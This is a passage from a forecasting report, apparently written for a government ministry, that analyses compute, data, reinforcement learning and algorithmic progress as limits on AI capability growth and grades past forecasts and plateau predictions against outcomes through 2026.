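Electricity seems less likely to be the main limit. Epoch AI expects the power demand of frontier AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year, so a training run that needed one gigawatt today would need about nine in late 2029. All AI data centres together would use roughly 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place, and developers already spread training across several data centres to avoid this. Late power connections usually delay data centres rather than cancel them, so a shortage would probably slow the growth of compute but not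 end it.

Developers can also no longer easily increase training compute by training for longer. Frontier training runs have reportedly settled at around two months, and a developer who trains for much longer risks finishing a model with outdated chips and methods. Future growth will have to come mostly from larger clusters and better chips, which cost money.

### Data

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would be about 20 times as large after three years. In 2025, Epoch AI warned that developers could plausibly exhaust the public text written by people before 2027. It still didn't expect a lack of data to stop progress, because developers could also train on images, video and synthetic data, which AI models generate.

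That deadline is now a few weeks away, and pretraining is improving faster than before. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining only. Log-perplexity is another name for a model's loss:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69. A perfect predictor would score zero.

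OpenAI tested the models on code it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the same data as evidence for the claim in its title.

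Models can keep improving for years while one input stalls, if developers have another way to improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this test than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A forecaster who looked only at pretraining in late 2025 could reasonably have called it a plateau, but OpenAI's models had kept getting more capable, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

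The acceleration could partly be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Some models also divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole change, which seems right given how large it is. Either way, the new rate can't last long. A model that started at 0.70 and improved by 0.156 a year would predict everything perfectly after four and a half years, which is impossible because nobody can fully predict what a programmer will write. But a flattening loss curve wouldn't imply a plateau in capability, as the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show.

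### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning partly solves the data problem, because the model produces its own training material by attempting problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. If the time horizon doubles with roughly every five points, a 22-point gain would make it about 21 times as long.

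Such gains may not continue, because developers can raise reinforcement learning's share of training compute from small to large only once. If the share was 1% when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and grew sevenfold a year, it would have reached about half by September 2026, leaving little room for it to grow.

No slowdown has appeared so far, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models in November. nostalgebraist finds that progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic has been roughly linear since each sped up. OpenAI sped up about a year before Anthropic, so if the reserve were running out, OpenAI's progress should have slowed first.

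But the argument may still be right, because improvements in pretraining may be hiding smaller gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve rapidly in early 2026, about when those gains might have been expected to shrink, so overall progress could have continued at the same rate. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes because they don't know how much compute each receives. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how it allocates its compute. Those figures would help settle the question if they separated reinforcement learning from pretraining.

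If the reserve ran out and nothing replaced it, progress might return to the 6 ECI points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. That would be a severe slowdown but not a plateau, because the horizon would still grow about 12-fold in three years.

### Better methods

Ho and colleagues separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. For a fixed set of methods, they assume that

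capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures how good the methods are and k how much extra compute helps. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation includes models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168.

Compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, so the first term adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or about 0.25 capability units a year. Better methods add about 0.30. Together these make up the 0.55 units a year by which frontier models had been improving. A sixfold increase in compute would also add about 0.30 units, so Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

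That estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which Llama generation is used to estimate k. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizons to estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. It also relies on Llama models to estimate the value of compute, so the two results aren't fully independent.

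In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

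Astra's estimated training compute is more than nine times that limit. If methods improve sixfold a year, a ninefold difference in compute is equivalent to about 15 months of progress. This doesn't establish that Anthropic is 15 months ahead, because Astra's figure is an outside estimate and "most" models may not include the best ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggests that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

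Finding good methods may also take a lot of compute, even when the final training run is small, because researchers have to test their ideas. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute can run many experiments before it trains the final model. If compute for those experiments stopped growing, new methods might arrive more slowly.

Some methods also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher comparing models from different years would credit the whole factor of 4 to the method, even though the gain also depended on the much larger run.

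Davidson thinks this hardly affects companies' own measurements, because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute doesn't change much in that time. Ho and colleagues used models released over several years, so their sixfold figure is more likely to include gains that depended on growing compute. So 0.30 units a year is probably an optimistic estimate of the progress better methods could bring if compute stayed fixed.

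### What a slowdown in compute would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues examine the case in which better methods depend entirely on compute. They assume that the time horizon rises with effective compute, and that researchers find better methods at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. After a few months of adjustment, this gives

growth of methods = (λ/β) × growth of compute for experiments

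where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, the growth of the horizon is then proportional to the growth of compute. Halving one halves the other, and if compute stops growing, the horizon eventually stops too.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They mostly estimated the models' time horizons from benchmark scores. On a logarithmic chart, horizons rose in a nearly straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. Tenfold more compute made the horizon almost three times as long. The line flattened a little at the top, and they acknowledge that two families aren't much evidence.

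They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon moved from 2029 to 2033, and the delay was seven years at 80% reliability. The delays were longer if they allowed for the flattening at the top of the line.

Those dates already look too late, because they extended the old doubling time of seven months, and Astra reached a one-week horizon in September 2026. The speed-up also contradicts the model's assumption of strictly proportional growth. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which under that assumption would have required compute growth to rise from 4.3-fold to about 17-fold a year. No such rise happened. Instead, reasoning models made the same compute more productive. A shortage of compute could still slow the search for the next such method.

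Progress depends on researchers as well as their experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues included the growth of OpenAI's staff, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their estimates exclude the possibility that automating AI research makes up for scarce compute.

Suppose now that compute growth halves at the start of 2028, from 4.3-fold to about 2.1-fold a year. If a horizon would otherwise have arrived m months after the slowdown began, and progress continues at a fraction r of its old speed, then

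delay = m × (1/r − 1)

If progress depends entirely on compute, r is 0.5 and the delay equals m. If methods keep improving at the old rate, only the contribution of compute halves. Using Ho and colleagues' figures, progress then falls from 0.55 to about 0.42 units a year, so r is 0.77 and the delay is 0.3 × m. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in early December 2026.

| Milestone | Doubling time before 2028 | Date without a slowdown | Delay if methods depend on compute | Delay if methods keep their pace |
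|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on month-long tasks | 3.6 months | July 2027 | none | none |
| 50% success on month-long tasks | 7 months | February 2028 | 2 months | under 1 month |
| 90% success on month-long tasks | 3.6 months | June 2028 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 90% success on month-long tasks | 7 months | December 2029 | 24 months | 7 months |
| 50% success on tasks of a working year | 3.6 months | August 2028 | 7 months | 2 months |
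| 50% success on tasks of a working year | 7 months | March 2030 | 27 months | 8 months |

On the fast trend, models pass the first milestone before compute growth slows and reach the others only a few months late. On the slow trend, the same slowdown could delay reliable month-long audits by two years. A slowdown delays later milestones more, so it is also more serious for hospital work than for METR's tasks. If audits required a horizon eight times as long as METR's tasks suggest, models on the fast trend would reach 90% success in spring 2029 without a slowdown, but could take until autumn 2030 with one.

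None of these cases is a plateau. Even if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 54% of its old rate by Ho and colleagues' figures, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 6.7 months. A forecaster who expects a shortage of compute to cause a plateau therefore has to believe both that growth in compute will stop, rather than just slow, and that methods will stop improving without it.

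### Limits by decision

Developers and governments could also deliberately stop capability from rising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on "pacing the frontier". OpenAI's chief scientist made a more specific proposal on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on "common limits", based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One condition for crossing a limit might be a better method of monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea.

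Pachocki expects important new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit at that level could affect models well before 2029, because OpenAI's scores have been falling quickly.

Such a limit would be hard to make work with log-perplexity alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Even if a limit had held GPT-4o's successors to GPT-4o's pretraining loss, OpenAI could still have built o3. Developers at the limit would have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica, citing Anthropic's response, notes that they could also spend the wait finding better ways to train.

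Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300. If the second model's loss per token is 0.70, the first's is 0.91. A common limit at 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models were equally good. Measuring loss per word or per character would remove this particular problem.

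A cap on training compute would be easier to define, but it wouldn't stop models from becoming more capable. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in late 2029 would match one that needs about 2 × 10²⁸ today. backslashN worries that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters will fail because dangerous models may soon need much less compute than the monitors look for. Rules that apply above a certain amount of compute have the same problem. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended lowering one such threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish thinks regulators should also consider what models can do.

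Enforcement may be easier than these problems suggest, at least for a while. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of it. But Pachocki's limits would end once developers met the conditions for crossing them, so the result would be a pause of unknown length rather than a lasting plateau.

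Forecasters can't get the probability of such an agreement from a curve fitted to past models. They should estimate it separately and say whether a forecast assumes it, as the AI Futures Project does when it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The ministry shouldn't write rules only for the software of 2026 because a limit is possible. Even if a limit took effect at the end of 2027 and held until 2029, models on the fast trend would already complete more than half of the month-long tasks METR might give them.

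## How past forecasts and past predictions of a plateau turned out

Arguments about chips and methods leave a lot of room for opinion, so the ministry's officials may want to know who has been right before. Enough forecasts have reached their target dates to give a partial answer. Most forecasters expected too little progress, some expected too much, and those who expected progress to stop soon did worst.

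### Forecasts made three or more years ahead

Few people made three-year forecasts of AI that were precise enough to score. The best collection comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The tournament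 closed a month before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses the underestimates.

METR's time horizons allow another three-year test. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds in February 2019 and GPT-4's was 3.6 minutes in November 2023, so the horizon had doubled roughly every 8.6 months. A forecaster who extended that trend for three years would have predicted about 66 minutes for late 2026, and one who assumed a plateau would have predicted 3.6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, so the trend forecast was too low by a factor of 36 and the plateau forecast by a factor of nearly 670. Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2023, because METR hadn't yet measured the horizons. This is also only one case, but it shows that a trend forecast can be badly wrong even when progress doesn't plateau.

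In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. He reviews the results in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He was roughly right that developers would spend over $100 million on training in 2023 and earn it back, that by 2025 they would care less about making models bigger than about running them longer before they answered, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026 without affecting economic growth. He was too early on new chip factories, nearly all of which ran late, and on AI propaganda, which he thought would split the internet into separate political camps.

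Kokotajlo says he got lucky with the exact years. People also remember the essay because it turned out well, and have forgotten most other stories about the future written in 2021.

### A survey from the time of the "wall"

At the end of 2024, many people were asking whether AI was "hitting a wall", as Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, recall. They helped to run a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

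| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
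| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the latest monthly rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and they would have been much too low if the respondents had expected progress to plateau. Some respondents had newer information than others because OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, while the survey was open.

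The respondents were unusually bullish about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI also found that those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected them later. An accurate one-year forecast is therefore little evidence that the same person is right about 2030.

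Respondents were too optimistic on only one benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-shaped curve and would soon be close to 90%. But about 13% of the problems had never been solved by any model, and between 5% and 10% are probably faulty, so scores had less room to rise than it seemed.

### Forecasts since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the forecasts of the past 18 months, including his own. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table compares some of Todd's forecasts with those of Cotra, ryan_greenblatt and *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checks the *AI 2027* forecasts against what happened.

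| Forecast | Made | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd: FrontierMath | 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest | 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cotra: 50% time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in September |
| Cotra: highest ECI score | January 2026 | 169 by the end of 2026 | 174 in November |
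| ryan_greenblatt: 50% time horizon | early 2025 | possibly 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-Bench Verified | April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue | April 2025 | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company's yearly revenue | April 2025 | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

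One of the two reasons Todd gives for his misses is that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the reasoning models' faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, much like using a damped trend, but his forecasts missed because the faster trend continued.

His other mistake was to read percentage scores as if they were distances. On Epoch AI's curve, a steady gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success by a steady factor, where

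odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the model's score. Going from 2% to 4% doubles the odds, and so, roughly, does going from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores went from 2% in December 2024 to 40.7% a year later and 94% in September 2026. The odds doubled about five times in the first year and four and a half times in the next nine months, which is fairly steady progress. Somebody who looked only at the early percentages would have seen almost nothing happening.

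Cotra's forecasts have been both too high and too low. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated progress on every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, and still came third out of 421. Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 proved too low within two months. In March, Cotra guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and horizons double every 3.6 months, the figure will be nearer 80 hours at the end of December. The January forecast would then be too low by a factor of about three, and the March guess slightly too high.

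### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI specialists surveyed in October 2023 typically expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem of that kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In a similar survey of over 1,000 specialists in December 2024, the median was about 2054, as Todd reports. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

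Forecasters who were following AI more closely did only somewhat better. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. Todd gave it 7%. In January 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that AI still wouldn't be able to write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch by the end of the year. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected the breakthrough. In July 2025 he thought world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but the breakthrough came about two months later than Schmidt predicted.

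Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Erdil warned about this kind of error. But the ministry should be careful about drawing a lesson for hospitals, because much of an auditor's judgement is harder to check than a proof.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. An eight-hour horizon by August would have fitted those arguments, but GPT-5 came in at just over two hours. It took until February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, for a model to pass eight hours.

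After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. On that path, it would have reached one week between March and July 2027, depending on which of METR's measurements of GPT-5 is used as the starting point. Astra reached a one-week horizon in September 2026, six to ten months earlier. Greenblatt had given too much weight first to the arguments for a fast year and then to a few slow months.

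*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it mixes predictions about benchmark scores with predictions about politics and company finances. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the results depend on the method. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% to 84%.

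The scenario did well on revenue and on how much software work AI would take over, but badly on politics. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened, and public concern about AI has grown much less than expected. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also found AI's contribution to the speed of research far behind the scenario's schedule. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the same measure five months ahead of schedule. Most of that change must have come from new information about Anthropic rather than from three months of progress, so even estimates of what has already happened are uncertain.

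Kokotajlo's own dates have moved as much. He forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. His median was late 2029 at the end of 2025 and mid-2028 a few months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August his median was November 2027. Lifland, using the same model and evidence, had a median of January 2030.

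Company leaders' forecasts failed most visibly in 2025. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans that year, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of these had happened by January 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, thought AI would probably do any screen-based job better and more cheaply than a person by the following year. Epoch AI's trial of AI on its own office work shows that this hasn't happened either.

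In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* In August 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought things were "pretty well on track" and that such a system could be built by the end of 2026. The deadline is now close, and AI has met part of that description in mathematics but not in most other fields.

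When leaders say that something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. That rule fits the past 18 months fairly well, but it would have failed badly on self-driving cars. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Musk promised full autonomy within about a year in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025.

### Predictions of a plateau

Claims that AI progress was reaching a plateau came in two waves. The first followed reports in late 2024 that larger models were disappointing their developers. On 12 November 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI was "struggling to improve its next big AI model". (The headline appears beside a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, in *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*.) The story may well have been right about OpenAI's pretraining, which hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But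 it was wrong as a warning about AI in general, as OpenAI's announcement of o3 showed about five weeks later.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* calls progress "pretty slow and incremental". The essay describes the improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini, a model from early 2025, as only moderate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out within weeks of o3-mini, and Astra's time horizon is about 40 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

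GPT-5 set off the second wave in August 2025. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, described the releases since o3 as "more incremental updates". Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI at the White House, went further and considered the idea of imminent human-level AI disproven, a claim that *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* disputes. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, saw a growing consensus that "progress from scaling alone is slowing down". By the end of the year, many people's forecasts for transformative AI were later than they had been before reasoning models existed, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

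Within six months of GPT-5's release, the longest time horizon had more than tripled, from 3.6 hours to about 12. Within fifteen months, the record ECI score had risen from 150 to 174. Ge and colleagues published their sigmoid forecast in the middle of this period, and it proved wrong almost immediately.

Hardly any of these people gave a date or a number, so it would be unfair to count them all as failed forecasters. Yoon expected a financial crash but thought that frontier research would continue. Wildeford was describing how new models felt to use, and rapid progress feels slow when it comes in small steps, especially to someone expecting another GPT-4. Almost three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas companies now release models every few months. If capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, models released two months apart differ by little more than two points, which a user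 may not notice and the index can barely measure.

### Solar power, birth rates and aircraft

Forecasters outside AI have made the same mistake for much longer. Every year, the International Energy Agency publishes projections of how much solar power will be added. In a chart that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the agency repeatedly predicts that yearly additions will level off from about the year of publication, and each time they keep growing. The agency's best-known projections assume that governments will do no more than they have already announced, which may explain part of the error but hardly all of it.

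United Nations demographers have done something similar with falling birth rates. In country after country, they projected that the decline would soon slow, but it continued at the same rate. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

A birth rate can't fall below zero, but the demographers let a limit that might be decades away bend the forecast for next year.

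However, Scott Alexander chose these cases because they are embarrassing, and anyone could make an equally embarrassing list of trends that did flatten, starting with the OECD's examples of airliners and antibiotics. Epidemics always level off, and forecasters can often say roughly when, because a disease runs out of people to infect and the size of the population is known. A forecast of flattening is well supported when someone has measured the limit, but nobody has done that for AI capability in general.

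### How much weight the record can bear

These misses are weaker evidence that forecasts of AI are too slow than they seem, because they aren't independent. Most of them cover the same two years, and many have the same cause, the faster progress of reasoning models. Ten forecasters who relied on the older trend would all have been wrong together, so the record is closer to one or two observations than to ten. If the fast trend had ended in 2025, the same people would now look too optimistic, and Greenblatt's critics would have been right to call his forecast for that year naive.

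Most of the forecasts also looked ahead by 18 months or less, while the ministry needs to look three years ahead. The three-year forecasts that can already be scored were made before reasoning models, and nobody can score one made since then until September 2027 at the earliest. The record is therefore a fair reason to lean towards faster progress over the next year, but a weaker reason to do so for 2029.

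Long-range forecasts are harder still to test, and they can shift too quickly to be much of a guide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts from the 339 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, known as LEAP, mostly fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said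 2047, assuming it happens this century. The median expert considered that 80% likely, which implies about a 40% chance of it happening by 2050.

The same panel's short-range forecasts have already proved too slow. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, its experts forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If Astra's is about ten hours, as METR's curve suggests, the horizon passed eight hours in September.

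The 2050 date could still be right, because the panel's definition covers every kind of office work, including judgement, at which models are still weak. A forecaster could underestimate progress in software every year and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades. But the ministry can't use the date as a reason to expect a plateau. The experts who gave it also expected AI to do longer and longer tasks in the meantime, and an audit of patient records doesn't require a machine that can do every job.
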